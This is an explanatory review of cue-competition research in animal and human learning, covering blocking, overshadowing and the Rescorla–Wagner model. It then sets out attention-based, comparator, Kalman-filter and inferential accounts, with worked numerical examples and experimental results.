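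Each pair adds up to 1, so all four animals predict the outcome perfectly when both cues are present. While A and X always occur together, the error depends only on the sum of their values. Nothing in the animal's experience favours one way of dividing that sum over another, and the rule stops at the first division it reaches. That division depends on the cues' starting values, so earlier training permanently affects how credit is divided.

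This changes when the cues come apart. Yuille (2005), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, proved that the average strengths at the end of learning have a unique solution if a certain matrix is invertible. For the ordinary rule, this matrix records how often each cue occurs and how often each pair occurs together. If A and X never appear apart, all its entries for these two cues are equal and it has no inverse. If either sometimes appears without the other, the matrix for the two cues does have an inverse. There is then only one end point, and the initial strengths make no difference to it. (Redundancy can involve more than two cues. In the relative validity experiment, X is present exactly when either A or B is, so the three strengths have no unique solution.)

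Suppose X is completely blocked, with A's strength at 1 and X's at 0, but X is the better predictor because the outcome always follows the two together and never follows A alone. Each time A appears alone, it loses 30% of its strength. The next compound trials produce a positive error, which restores three quarters of the loss to A and gives one quarter to X because A is three times as salient. If enough compound trials follow to bring the sum back to 1, each A-alone trial lowers A by 7.5% overall. After nine A-alone trials, X has just overtaken A, at 0.504 against 0.496. After 30, A is down to about 0.10, and X has most of the strength even though the animal learned about A first.

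How long this takes depends mainly on how often the exceptions occur. Nine exceptions take about 90 trials if A appears alone on one trial in ten, and about 900 if it appears alone on one in a hundred. For most of those 900 trials, the animal would still rely mainly on A. This may be why 16 trials were too few for Kamin's noise-trained rats to learn that only the light distinguished danger from safety.

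Trials with A alone do not help X if the outcome still follows, because A remains a perfect predictor and X stays at zero. X's strength can change only on trials when X is present. Suppose the animal first receives the compound, ending with X at 0.25, and then receives A alone with the outcome until A reaches 1. X remains at 0.25 during the A-alone trials. If the compound then returns, the combined prediction is 1.25 and X starts to lose strength.

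Vogel, Glynn and Wagner (2015), in *Cue competition effects in human causal learning*, compared the two orders in people. Sixteen Yale students played allergists working out which foods caused a patient's reactions. When they learned that one food caused a reaction on its own before seeing it paired with a second food, they rated the second food 22 points lower than a control food on a 100-point scale. When they learned about the pair first, the difference was close to zero (−0.2 points). This agrees with the rule, although other researchers have found blocking in the second order too, usually a weaker effect.

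### What the model gets wrong

Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) concluded in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* that the model had stimulated much useful research, but that this was no reason to regard it as correct. Fixman and colleagues say it is still the standard baseline for newer models. Many of its failures come from reducing everything an animal knows about a cue to one number.

An animal that has stopped responding to a cue often starts again after a rest (*spontaneous recovery*), and it relearns the cue faster than it first learned it. The model predicts neither effect, because in it a strength that has fallen to zero is the same as one that was never there. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* shows that strength lost through overexpectation can also return in crickets. Responding to an overshadowed or blocked cue sometimes recovers when the experimenter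 weakens its companion, even though the cue itself is absent during that training. Vogel and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who blamed one food in a harmful pair more after learning that the other was harmless alone.

The model also mispredicts what happens to conditioned inhibitors. If an inhibitor with a strength of −1 appears alone without the outcome, the error is +1, so its strength should gradually return to zero, but in experiments it does not.

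Because the model adds up the strengths of cues, it also cannot explain how animals learn that A and X each signal food but the two together do not. Two positive strengths cannot add up to zero. One remedy, available in the PALMS simulator, is to treat the combination as an extra cue with its own strength.

Learning can also happen without the outcome. If an experimenter pairs a light with a tone and later pairs the tone with food, the animal may respond to the light (*sensory preconditioning*). The model predicts no learning in the first stage, because λ and all the strengths are zero. If the experimenter instead pairs the tone with food first, then presents the light before the tone without food, the model predicts that the light will become an inhibitor, but it usually comes to produce a response like the tone's (*higher-order conditioning*). Temporal-difference learning, a later extension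 of the rule, can explain the second result.

The model also updates once per trial and ignores time within the trial. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with two groups of mice. For one group, A and X lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended in a pellet. For the other, they lasted 10 seconds on average and ended in a pellet half the time, so food arrived at the same rate per second. If the mice learned how much food to expect per trial, the second group would expect half a pellet from each cue and one from the compound. They received one pellet on compound trials, so they should have shown little or no overexpectation, but both groups showed about the same amount.

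Finally, the model keeps each cue's salience fixed. If the outcome shrinks when X is added to A, the error is negative and the model predicts that X will become an inhibitor, yet in some experiments X has come to signal the outcome instead. The model also predicts that presenting a new cue repeatedly with no outcome will change nothing, since λ and V are both zero. But Lubow and Moore found in 1959 that such exposure slows later learning about the cue, an effect called *latent inhibition*. According to Pearce and Bouton, Wagner and Rescorla accepted that experience might change α but did not specify how.

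## Do animals learn which cues to attend to?

Animals learn slowly about a cue that has often appeared without an outcome. This effect, called latent inhibition, is hard to explain if a cue's salience never changes. Several theorists therefore let a cue's learning rate change with experience, and called this rate its *associability*. Their idea suggests another explanation of blocking, in which a rat that already fears a noise learns to ignore the light that comes with it. The light would then stay hard to learn about even after it became useful.

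### How a familiar cue loses attention

Rats often turn towards something new. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, describe experiments by Kaye and Pearce in which untrained rats reared up when a light came on, or touched the bulb with their snouts or paws. They did this less and less as the light kept coming on with no consequence, and more when food followed it. Holland saw the same pattern with sounds, which made the rats startle or jerk their heads. Repeated exposure to a cue without consequence reduces both an animal's interest in it and how quickly the animal learns about it.

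Latent inhibition also depends on the relationship between the cue and the place where the animal first met it. Honey and Good found that rats oriented less to a cue when another cue reliably came before it, so animals may stop attending to a cue partly because they expect it. Killcross and Balleine found that rats exposed to a cue while hungry were later slow to learn that it signalled food, and rats exposed to it while thirsty were slow to learn that it signalled water. A theory with one learning rate per cue cannot easily explain this, because the same cue seems to need different rates for different outcomes.

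However, animals may learn slowly for reasons other than lost attention. Hall and Rodriguez suggested that a new cue makes an animal expect something important to happen. If nothing ever does, the animal builds up inhibition, which later interferes with the response the experimenter is trying to train. Latent inhibition is therefore a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner model but only indirect evidence for a theory of attention.

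### Two opposite rules

Nicholas Mackintosh (1975) proposed that animals attend to whichever cue predicts the outcome best. *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* sets out the rule in this form:

ΔV = αθ(λ − V)

α rises if |λ − V| < |λ − Vr|, and otherwise falls

Here θ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, Vr is the summed strength of the *other* cues present, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. Each cue has its own error, λ − V, as in the learning rules that came before Rescorla and Wagner. The other cues affect only the attention a cue receives, which rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than they do and falls if it does not.

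John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall (1980) started from the opposite idea. An animal has little to gain from studying a cue whose consequences it already knows, so it should attend to cues that have recently come before something unexpected. In their rule,

α after a trial = |λ − ΣV|

ΔV = Sαλ

where S is the cue's fixed salience. The first line is an *unsigned* prediction error: an outcome that is larger than expected and one that is smaller both raise associability. The second line contains no error at all. The outcome itself drives learning, and earlier surprises determine how much the animal learns from it. When the cues predict more than the animal receives, it instead forms a separate inhibitory association, which is subtracted from the prediction.

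The 1980 rule explains latent inhibition too well. A new cue followed by nothing involves no error, so its associability drops to zero after one presentation. Fixman and colleagues use a revision by Pearce, Kaye and Hall that averages over recent trials:

new α = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) × old α

If γ is 0.1, a cue's associability falls from 1 to 0.12 over 20 presentations without an outcome. An animal would then still learn about the cue, but at roughly an eighth of the original speed.

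### Blocking on the first compound trial

The two attention rules and the Rescorla–Wagner model all produce blocking, but they differ in when it begins. In the table below, A and X are equally salient, λ is 1, and X starts with a learning rate of 0.1. A starts with a strength of 1 in the blocking group and zero in the overshadowing control. Mackintosh gave only the direction in which attention changes, so the calculation uses a formula from *Value-driven attention and associative learning models* (Jeong, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Its rate constant is set to 1, and attention stays the same when two cues predict equally well.

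| Rule | X after 1 compound trial: blocked | Control | X after 8 trials: blocked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Mackintosh | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Pearce–Hall | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, A leaves no prediction error, so X gains nothing even on the first trial. Mackintosh's rule calculates a separate error for X, so X gains as much as the control cue on that trial. Attention to X then halves because X was a much worse predictor than A. X gains 0.045 on the second trial and less on each later trial.

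Under the Pearce–Hall rule, X also gains the full 0.10 on the first trial, because a new cue starts with high associability. But A had predicted the outcome, so nothing surprising happened and X's associability falls to zero. (X later loses a little strength because A and X together now predict slightly too much.)

Kamin's results did not fit either side neatly. Blocked rats learned a little about the light, and they did so on the first compound trial, as both attention rules predict. But these rules also predict that blocked rats will learn as much on that trial as untrained rats. Kamin's comparison did not test this prediction, as it used rats that had never been exposed to the light.

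In 1975, Mackintosh found that earlier training with one cue did not reduce what rats learned about the other on the first compound trial. Blocking appeared only on later trials, as his theory predicted. Azorlosa and Cicala later showed blocking after ten compound trials, in comparison with rats that had no earlier training. Another control group received shocks without any signal before the compound trials, in case the shocks alone changed how rats learned. Azorlosa and Cicala then found blocking after a single compound trial as well.

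Other laboratories have also found one-trial blocking. These positive results should carry more weight than Mackintosh's negative one, because one trial produces little learning and an experiment can easily miss a difference between groups. If blocking can begin on the first compound trial, a loss of attention that starts only after that trial cannot be its whole cause, though it could still add to blocking on later trials.

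Overshadowing on the first trial would be a problem for all three rules, since neither cue has any strength when the trial begins. Sosa and Treviño cite experiments by James and Wagner in which rats had one pairing of a compound with shock. Afterwards, each cue alone suppressed the rats' licking less than the compound did. However, a cue on its own also differs from the compound the rats were trained with, and that difference could weaken the response without any competition during learning.

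### When the outcome shrinks

Kamin removed blocking by making the shock stronger, which all three rules can explain. Making the outcome weaker distinguishes between the rules better. Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh (1976) trained rats to expect two shocks after a cue, then left out the second shock when they added another cue. The rats learned to fear the added cue, although it came with less shock than they expected. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction* reports a similar effect when the experimenter reduced a reward.

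When the outcome shrinks as cue X is added to a trained cue A, the Rescorla–Wagner model wrongly predicts that X will become an inhibitor. Mackintosh's rule does better because it calculates each cue's error separately. Suppose A predicts 1 and the outcome shrinks to 0.4. X's error is positive, at 0.4, so X gains strength. A is wrong by 0.6, which makes X the better predictor, so X also gains attention. If the outcome shrinks only to 0.7, A remains the better predictor, but attention to X falls more slowly than in ordinary blocking.

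The Pearce–Hall explanation depends on how the rat represents the shocks. If it treats them as separate events, the missing second shock surprises it and keeps X's associability high. The first shock can then strengthen X even though the rat expected it, because learning under this rule does not require an error. If the rat instead adds the shocks together, the total is smaller than it predicted, and the revised equations that Fixman and colleagues use produce only inhibitory learning, as the Rescorla–Wagner model does.

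### Learning later about a blocked cue

If animals learn to ignore the added cue during blocking, they should learn about it slowly even when there is something new to learn. Rodríguez, Alonso and Lombas (2006) tested this in rats in *Previous blocking trials impede learning about the added CS*. The rats first learned that cue A signalled a weak shock, then received A and an added cue together with the same weak shock. When the researchers later made the shock stronger, the rats learned less about the added cue than they would have without the earlier blocking trials.

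A stronger shock creates a new error for every cue present. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the blocked cue has no strength but has kept all its salience, so it should gain strength as fast as a new cue would. Both attention rules correctly predict that it will gain more slowly.

The two rules predict different durations for the handicap. Under the original Pearce–Hall rule, the first strong shock is surprising, so it restores X's associability for the next trial, although averaging over several trials would slow the recovery. Under Mackintosh's rule, attention to X continues to fall despite the surprise, because A still predicts the shock better than X does. If λ rises from 1 to 2, for example, A's prediction is off by 1 and X's by 2.

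Familiarity is a simpler explanation. The rats had met the blocked cue many times, and animals learn slowly about familiar cues even when those cues were never blocked, an effect called latent inhibition. This explanation hardly competes with Pearce and Hall's theory, in which latent inhibition and inattention to a blocked cue both occur because nothing surprising followed the cue. Mackintosh's theory attributes the inattention to the presence of a better predictor, and testing that requires a comparison cue that is equally familiar but was never presented with a better predictor. Sosa and Treviño cite one study in which an overshadowed cue ended up with less associability than a control cue, which suggests that competition can lower associability even without a separate first stage of training.

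### Evidence that good predictors gain attention

Mackintosh's theory also predicts that attention will carry over to new problems. Mackintosh and Little (1969) showed pigeons displays that varied in both colour and the angle of a line. For some birds only the colour indicated which display led to food, and for others only the angle did. All the birds then had a new problem with unfamiliar colours and angles. They learned it faster if the useful dimension was the same as before.

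This result is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model, because the associative strength a red display gains does little to help a pigeon tell blue from green. The pigeons seem to have learned something about colour in general. A new colour may resemble an old one, which could complicate this interpretation, but resemblance would carry over responses to particular colours rather than make all colour discriminations easier.

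People show a related effect with individual cues. In an experiment by Le Pelley and McLaren, some foods indicated which of two reactions a patient would have, while other foods eaten alongside them did not. In a second stage, both kinds of food predicted new reactions equally well, yet people learned more about the foods that had been informative before. *Effects of Outcome Predictability on Human Learning* calls this *learned predictiveness* and says that the evidence generally supports faster learning about previously predictive cues. However, eye-tracking evidence in *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* indicates that a cue's strength relative to the cues shown with it does not fully explain which cues people look at, so it may not be the only reason for the faster learning.

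### Evidence that good predictors lose attention

Hall and Pearce (1979) found an effect in the opposite direction. One group of rats had 66 pairings of a tone with a weak shock, a second had 66 pairings of a light with the weak shock, and a third heard the tone alone 66 times. The researchers then paired the tone with a strong shock for all three groups.

The light group learned fastest about the tone, which was new to them. The rats that had already learned that the tone signalled a weak shock were slower, although they should have had a head start. Rats that had heard the tone alone were slowest. Fixman and colleagues simulated this design with an extended version of Mackintosh's theory and got the wrong order, with the tone and weak shock group learning fastest. In the simulation, the tone's attention value rose from 0.5 to about 1 during the weak shocks because the tone predicted them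 well. The Pearce–Kaye–Hall model produced the correct order.

So a good predictor sometimes becomes easier to learn about and sometimes harder. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* relates this to two reasons an outcome might surprise an animal. If food follows a cue at random half the time, any single outcome is mostly noise, and the animal should change its expectations slowly. If the cue's meaning has changed, the animal's old expectations are out of date, and it should learn quickly. Both situations produce errors, so a rule that always raises or always lowers the learning rate after an error will be wrong in one of them.

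The experiments also measure different things. Under Mackintosh's rule, attention to a cue depends on how it compares with the other cues present. The Hall and Pearce experiment used only one tone and tested how readily the rats would revise what they knew about it. An animal can have nothing new to learn about a cue even when that cue is the best predictor available. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* accordingly treats the two influences as potentially separate processes.

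*Uncertainty and predictiveness determine attention to cues during human associative learning* reports an experiment that varied how well cues predicted an outcome and how uncertain the outcome was. Both affected attention in the same people, but only predictiveness went on to affect how quickly they learned in a second stage. The evidence that uncertainty speeds up learning is stronger in other animals than in people.

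### Models that combine the two

Mike Le Pelley (2004) gave each cue two changeable values, one following Mackintosh and the other Pearce and Hall, and multiplied them, so an animal learns quickly about a cue only when both are high. The Mackintosh value mainly determines which of the cues present the animal learns about, and the Pearce–Hall value adjusts the speed of learning according to the cue's history.

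Fixman and colleagues tested several models on *learned irrelevance*, in which the outcome is equally likely with and without a cue. In one simulated group, cue X appeared 40 times alone and 40 times with cue A, and the outcome followed half the trials of each type. A second group had the same cues without any outcome, and a third had no earlier experience. All three then had eight pairings of A with the outcome. In real experiments, animals learn most slowly about an irrelevant cue, faster about one they have met without any outcome, and fastest about a new one.

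The Pearce–Kaye–Hall model wrongly predicted faster early learning about the irrelevant cue than about the merely familiar one. The extended Mackintosh model predicted the slowest learning about the irrelevant cue, but no difference between a familiar cue and a new one. Le Pelley's hybrid model and a new model by Fixman and colleagues both predicted the right order. In the new model, a single associability falls with exposure and rises when a predictive cue comes before a surprising outcome. The two successful models explain the order differently. In Le Pelley's, the irrelevant cue loses most of its associability before the final training begins. In the new one, the irrelevant and familiar cues start that training with almost equal associability, which then recovers only for the familiar cue. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right.

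Guillem Esber and Mark Haselgrove (2011) used one value in a different way. Sosa and Treviño write their rule for a cue's salience as a sum of three parts:

α = φ + ε − kP

The first part, φ, is the salience that comes from the cue's physical properties. The second, ε, is acquired salience, which grows with everything important the cue predicts. The last part produces latent inhibition by reducing salience when the surroundings predict the cue itself (P), and k sets the size of the reduction.

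Unusually, the absence of an expected outcome also adds to a cue's acquired salience. Suppose food follows a cue only some of the time, leaving the cue with a strength of 0.9 for food and 0.4 for no food. The animal's expectation of food is the difference, 0.5, but the cue's acquired salience depends on the sum, 1.3. A cue that always leads to food might have strengths of 1 for food and 0 for no food, which sum to 1. A reliable cue therefore becomes more salient than an unimportant one, as Mackintosh proposed, and an uncertain cue can become more salient still, as Pearce and Hall proposed.

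People's attention to rewarded colours fits this idea fairly well. In Cho and Cho (2021), one colour earned 25 points every time and another earned 100 points on a quarter of trials, so both averaged 25 points. When the colours later appeared as distractions in a search task, the uncertain one slowed people down more. Jeong and colleagues compared several models on this and similar experiments. Esber and Haselgrove's salience was among the best fits overall, whereas Mackintosh's attention value consistently failed when only the certainty of the reward differed. These tasks measure distraction, though, and people may not learn faster about a colour that distracts them.

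Treviño and colleagues found evidence in mice that salience changes during training. The mice swam through a Y-shaped maze towards a hidden platform, guided by a visual cue. One group began with cues that were easy to tell apart and moved on to similar ones, and another saw the same pairs in reverse order. The easy-first group could still choose correctly when the cues were very similar, while the hard-first group performed at chance on equally similar pairs. In a later analysis, a model with both fixed and acquired salience fitted the learning curves better than simpler models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

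Some evidence also comes from the brain. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports brief dips in the chemical messenger acetylcholine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, when animals smelled odours in a learning task. The dips for the odour that called for a response grew steadily, while those for the other odour grew and then shrank. A hybrid model of attention reproduced both patterns.

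### What the newer models keep from Rescorla and Wagner

The extended Mackintosh model, Le Pelley's hybrid and the Esber–Haselgrove model all combine changes in attention with a shared prediction error. If cue A already predicts the outcome fully, this error is zero and cue X gains no associative strength, however much attention it receives. The models can therefore explain blocking on the first compound trial, which Mackintosh's original theory could not.

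The same change leaves them unable to explain why the added cue, X, came to signal shock in Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh's experiment. When the outcome is smaller than A predicts, the shared error is negative, so their equations make X inhibitory. If the animal treats a missing second shock as a separate event, the first shock is still fully predicted, so the animal learns nothing about X from it.

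Making the blocked cue more salient is another way to tell shared error and attention apart. Fixman and colleagues simulated an experiment by McNally and Cole, in which rats learned that A signalled shock and then had four trials each with the compounds AB and CD. Doubling the salience of B and its control, D, let B gain noticeably more strength in the Rescorla–Wagner model. It made almost no difference to B in the extended Mackintosh model, probably because A had gained so much attention during its earlier training. D gained strength in both models, so an experimenter who looked only at the gap between B and D could miss the difference between the models' predictions.

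Some findings don't fit any of these models. Haselgrove and colleagues (2025) showed people a cue repeatedly among other items and then tested how quickly they learned what it signalled. When the surrounding items kept changing, people learned faster about the familiar cue than about a new one, the reverse of latent inhibition. When the same few items kept returning, people showed ordinary latent inhibition. Fixman and colleagues could not reproduce this pattern with either the Pearce–Kaye–Hall model or Le Pelley's hybrid. When they set one value in the hybrid outside the range the theory allows, it predicted faster learning about the familiar cue, but for both groups.

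## Does a blocked animal fail to learn, or fail to show what it learned?

In the models described so far, an animal responds weakly to a blocked cue because it learned little about it. In the 1980s, Ralph Miller and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, the *comparator hypothesis*, in which the animal learns about the blocked cue as well as any other animal does, but what it knows about the accompanying cue keeps it from responding. If they are right, the missing response could return without further training on the blocked cue.

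### The comparator hypothesis

Suppose a rat receives a light (A) and a noise (X) together, followed by shock. *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit* (Denniston, Savastano and colleagues, 2003) proposes that the rat forms three associations: between X and shock, between X and A, and between A and shock. In this account, the strength of each association depends only on how noticeable the two events are and how close together they occur. A and X do not share a prediction error, so A cannot reduce what the rat learns about X.

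The competition happens at the test. X brings shock to mind directly, and the strength of this direct route is the strength of the X–shock association. X also brings shock to mind indirectly, through A. The strength of this indirect route is the X–A association multiplied by the A–shock association. The rat responds more to X when the direct route is stronger relative to the indirect one. The table uses invented strengths and treats the comparison as a subtraction.

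| Training | X–shock | X–A | A–shock | Indirect route | Direct minus indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A and X together (overshadowing) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A first, then A and X together (blocking) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| A and X together, then A without shock | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The rat knows equally well in all four cases that shock follows X. In the last row, the hypothesis predicts that *extinguishing* A (repeatedly presenting it without shock) will restore responding to X. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts no effect, because X is absent from those trials and its strength cannot change.

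Kamin had looked for hidden learning by pairing the blocked light with shock again, and found no more than a single compound trial would produce. But he had never extinguished the rats' fear of the noise, so the noise could still have masked what they knew about the light.

### Getting the response back

Denniston and colleagues gave thirsty rats eight pairings of a compound, AX, with shock and eight pairings of another compound, BY, with shock. A and B were more noticeable than X and Y. The researchers then presented either A or B 216 times without shock, and measured fear of X by how much it slowed the rats' drinking. Rats in the A group feared X more than rats in the B group did, by about one standard deviation. Since both groups had the same amount of extinction, the recovery depended on extinguishing the cue that had been trained with X.

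A second experiment, with 96 rats, tested whether X could make rats fear another cue. After the extinction phase, the researchers played a new tone just before X four times, without shock. The rats came to fear the tone strongly if A had lost its connection with shock, but only weakly if B had.

Blocking is harder to reverse. In *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (1999), Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller tested both Kamin's two-stage design and a version with a single training phase. After 200 presentations of the blocking cue without shock, blocking had weakened in the single-phase version but not in the two-stage one. After 800, responding to the blocked cue recovered in the two-stage version too. An experimenter who stopped at 200 would have concluded that the rats in the two-stage version had not learned about the blocked cue.

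Overshadowing can also weaken without further trials with A. In *Counterconditioning of an Overshadowed Cue Attenuates Overshadowing*, Blaisdell, Denniston and colleagues (2000) paired the overshadowed cue, X, with a cue that already signalled sweet-tasting saccharin. Rats given these pairings later showed more fear of X than rats without the saccharin phase. If X had simply gained little strength, we would not expect this. The comparator hypothesis could explain it if presenting X without A weakened X's association with A more than its association with shock.

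Blocking also depends on time and place. If an animal learns about two blocking cues at different times, the more recent one at first suppresses responding to the target cue more strongly, but after a delay or a move to different surroundings, the earlier one does. *Blocking Is Not 'Pure' Cue Competition* (2022) reports two experiments in which the amount of blocking in rats depended on where they were tested. It attributes part of blocking to *interference*, in which learning about one cue makes it harder to retrieve what the animal knows about another, even if the two never appear together. A delay or a change of place teaches the rat nothing about the target cue, so these shifts suggest that it had learned more than it showed. The comparator hypothesis alone does not predict them, since a delay changes none of the three associations it relies on.

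Other laboratories have often failed to find recovery. In seven experiments by Holland, extinguishing the companion made animals respond *less* to the overshadowed or blocked cue. Denniston and colleagues suggested that his animals had responded to that cue partly because it resembled the compound, so anything that weakened responding to the compound also weakened responding to the cue. Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres found no recovery, but their companion cue was two minutes of silence, produced by switching off a background noise and a fan, which may be hard to extinguish. Two studies of taste aversion found no recovery either. Denniston and colleagues thought some detail of procedure was probably responsible, but could not identify it.

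A framework in *Selectivity in associative learning* suggests that cue competition should be reversible unless the animal failed to take in the cue, for instance because too many other things were happening. An experimenter could test this by distracting some animals during training.

### Learning about a cue that is absent

Recovery does not prove that the animal knew about X all along, because it might have learned about X while the experimenter was extinguishing A. Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994) made one change to the Rescorla–Wagner model to allow for this. They gave an absent cue a *negative* learning rate when a cue it used to appear with is present, so the two cues' strengths move in opposite directions.

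Suppose overshadowing has left A at 0.75 and X at 0.25, and A then appears without the outcome. The error is −0.75, so with a learning rate of 0.3, A loses 0.225 on the first trial. If X's learning rate while absent is −0.05, X gains about 0.04. By the time A reaches zero, X has risen to 0.375.

Dickinson and Burke (1996) proposed a different mechanism with much the same result. When A appears alone, it reminds the animal of both X and the outcome, and two events that come to mind together become associated.

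Both mechanisms require the animal to remember that A and X went together, and evidence from people supports this. Vogel and colleagues cite studies in which learning about one food after the compound changed ratings of its companion only in participants who remembered the pairing. Memory for the pairing made no such difference when participants learned about the single food first. Vogel and colleagues also gave people a second memory task to do at the same time, which interfered with recovery from overshadowing when the single food came after the compound, but not when it came before.

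Denniston and colleagues designed another experiment to separate these theories from their own. They used a buzzer in place of shock and made it frightening only at the end, because cues that already produce a strong response tend to resist later competition. The rats received eight pairings of AX with the buzzer, then four pairings of X and a new cue, Y, with the buzzer. One group then received 216 presentations of A alone, while the other only spent time in the chamber. Finally, both groups received four pairings of the buzzer with shock and were tested with Y.

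A and Y had never appeared together, so A should not have reminded the rats of Y directly. If A reminded them of X, and X of Y, the two theories predict that extinguishing A would increase fear of Y. Instead, extinguishing A reduced fear of Y by about 2.4 standard deviations.

The comparator hypothesis can explain this if it is extended so that the companion's own associations are also subject to comparison. At first A masks what the rat knows about X, so X cannot mask Y. Extinguishing A unmasks X, and X then masks Y. Miller's group also needed this extension to explain why Williams (1996) found that a blocked cue does not block learning about another cue. Under the original hypothesis, the blocked cue's hidden association with shock should have let it block that learning.

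The researchers left out a control group that would have shown whether extinction of A, a tone, simply spread to Y, a series of clicks. They thought such spread was unlikely because they had not seen it in earlier experiments with the same sounds.

### Tracking related uncertainties

A third kind of acquisition theory has no special rule for absent cues. In *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, Gershman (2015) describes animals as using something like a *Kalman filter*, a statistical method for estimating quantities from noisy observations. The learner keeps an estimate of each cue's strength and a variance that measures its uncertainty about it. For each pair of cues, it keeps a *covariance*, which measures how its uncertainties about the two are related.

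After A and X together have led to food, the learner knows roughly what their strengths add up to, but not how much each contributes. If A turns out to be stronger than the learner thought, X must be weaker. The covariance between the two strengths is therefore negative.

On each trial, a cue's estimate changes by its *gain* times the prediction error:

gain = covariance between the cue's strength and the total prediction ÷ (variance of the total prediction + noise)

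When a cue appears alone, the numerator for that cue is its variance, and the numerator for an absent cue is its covariance with the one present.

In backward blocking, A is trained separately *after* the compound. In this example, both cues start with an estimate of 0, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0. The outcome is 1 and the noise is 0.5.

1. **A and X together, with the outcome.** The total prediction has a variance of 2, so each cue's gain is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4. The error is 1, and both estimates rise to 0.40. Each variance falls to 0.6, and the covariance becomes −0.4.
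2. **A alone, with the outcome.** The learner predicts 0.40, so the error is 0.60. A's gain is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or 0.55, and its estimate rises to 0.73. X's gain is −0.4 ÷ 1.1, or −0.36, and its estimate falls to 0.18.

If the outcome does not follow A on the second trial, the error is −0.40. A then falls to 0.18 and X rises to 0.55, and this rise in X is recovery from overshadowing. Van Hamme and Wasserman had to assume a negative learning rate for the absent cue, whereas here the negative rate follows from the learner's uncertainty. Gershman simulated recovery from overshadowing, blocking and overexpectation this way.

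The filter can also explain the experiment with Y, although Denniston and colleagues thought only the extended comparator hypothesis could. A is negatively related to X, and X to Y, so A and Y are positively related even though they were never presented together. Using the same starting values as above and the numbers of trials the rats had, the filter gives Y a strength of 0.31 before A's extinction and 0.05 afterwards. The experiment therefore counts against the two earlier acquisition theories, but it does not show that the rats failed to retrieve what they had learned.

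The filter predicts the effects of training order less well. If the true strengths do not drift over time, the same trials in reverse order give exactly the same result, 0.73 for A and 0.18 for X. Backward blocking should then be as strong as ordinary blocking, but Vogel and colleagues found only ordinary blocking. In rats, Miller and Matute found that extra pairings of A with shock after compound training did not reduce fear of X, although backward blocking did appear when the cues first signalled something neutral. The comparator hypothesis has the same problem, because it predicts that strengthening A will always weaken responding to X.

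Letting the strengths drift weakens backward effects in the filter, but it should weaken backward blocking and backward recovery from overshadowing about equally. Vogel and colleagues found recovery in both orders. People rated the remaining food 19 points above a control food when they learned beforehand that the other food in the pair was harmless, and 26 points above it when they learned this afterwards.

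The filter also has trouble explaining two other findings. The first is that a delay alone can change which cue controls responding. In the filter, a delay makes the learner less certain but leaves its estimates unchanged, so it should not have this effect. The second is that further training with A after the compound trials reduces blocking, as Pineño and Urushihara report in *When more is less*. The filter predicts that this training should maintain or increase blocking. The original comparator hypothesis also fails to predict the reduction, though the extended version can accommodate it.

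### Blocking as an inference

People may reach the same result by reasoning. Suppose apples give a patient a rash, and apples and beans together give the same rash. If beans also caused a rash, the two foods together should have caused a worse one, so beans are probably harmless. This argument assumes that effects add up (*additivity*). It also assumes that the rash could have been worse, because otherwise the beans might have an effect that didn't show.

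The reasoning account explains why people can show recovery from overshadowing without backward blocking. When the only outcomes are an allergic reaction or none, learning that apples are harmless means that beans must have caused the reaction, while learning that apples are harmful means that beans may or may not have contributed. But the same logic applies whichever evidence comes first, so it does not explain why Vogel and colleagues found blocking in the ordinary order.

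In *Reasoning Rats* (2006), Beckers, Miller and colleagues tested whether rats are sensitive to the same two conditions. In one experiment, some rats first learned that cues C and D each led to a shock, and that C and D together led to the *same* shock. Other rats received as many shocks, but in arrangements that gave no evidence about whether effects add up. All the rats then received 12 pairings of a single cue with shock, A for the blocking groups and B for the controls, followed by four pairings of A and X together with shock.

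In another experiment, rats first received shocks of two strengths without any cue. Some then had blocking training with the stronger shock, which was the strongest they had ever felt, and others had it with the weaker one. The table gives the difference between blocking and control groups in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean more blocking.

| Earlier experience | Blocking effect |
|---|---|
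| Two cues together gave the same shock as each alone | −0.07 |
| Three cues, each trained separately | 1.53 |
| One cue trained separately, two others only together | 2.48 |
| Blocking training used the strongest shock so far (0.75 mA) | 0.01 |
| Same 0.75 mA shock, but the rats had felt a stronger one | 1.39 |
| Weaker shock (0.4 mA), and the rats had felt a stronger one | 1.38 |

Blocking disappeared whenever the inference was unsound. The two groups trained with 0.75 mA had identical blocking training and differed only in their earlier experience. In standard associative models, what an animal learns about C and D doesn't carry over to A and X. When Beckers and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner model, it predicted *more* blocking with a stronger shock.

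Associative theorists can reply that the training with C and D taught rats to treat any compound as a single new cue, so what they had learned about A no longer applied to AX. If so, control rats given this training should have responded less to X alone, but they did not. The reply also doesn't explain the effect of shock strength, because the rats that showed that effect had encountered no cues beforehand.

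The rats need not have reasoned deliberately or in words. Beckers and colleagues point out that a statistical learner could compare possible causal structures and use experience to decide whether the effects of causes add together. The Kalman filter, as Gershman describes it, cannot do this because it always adds the cues' strengths.

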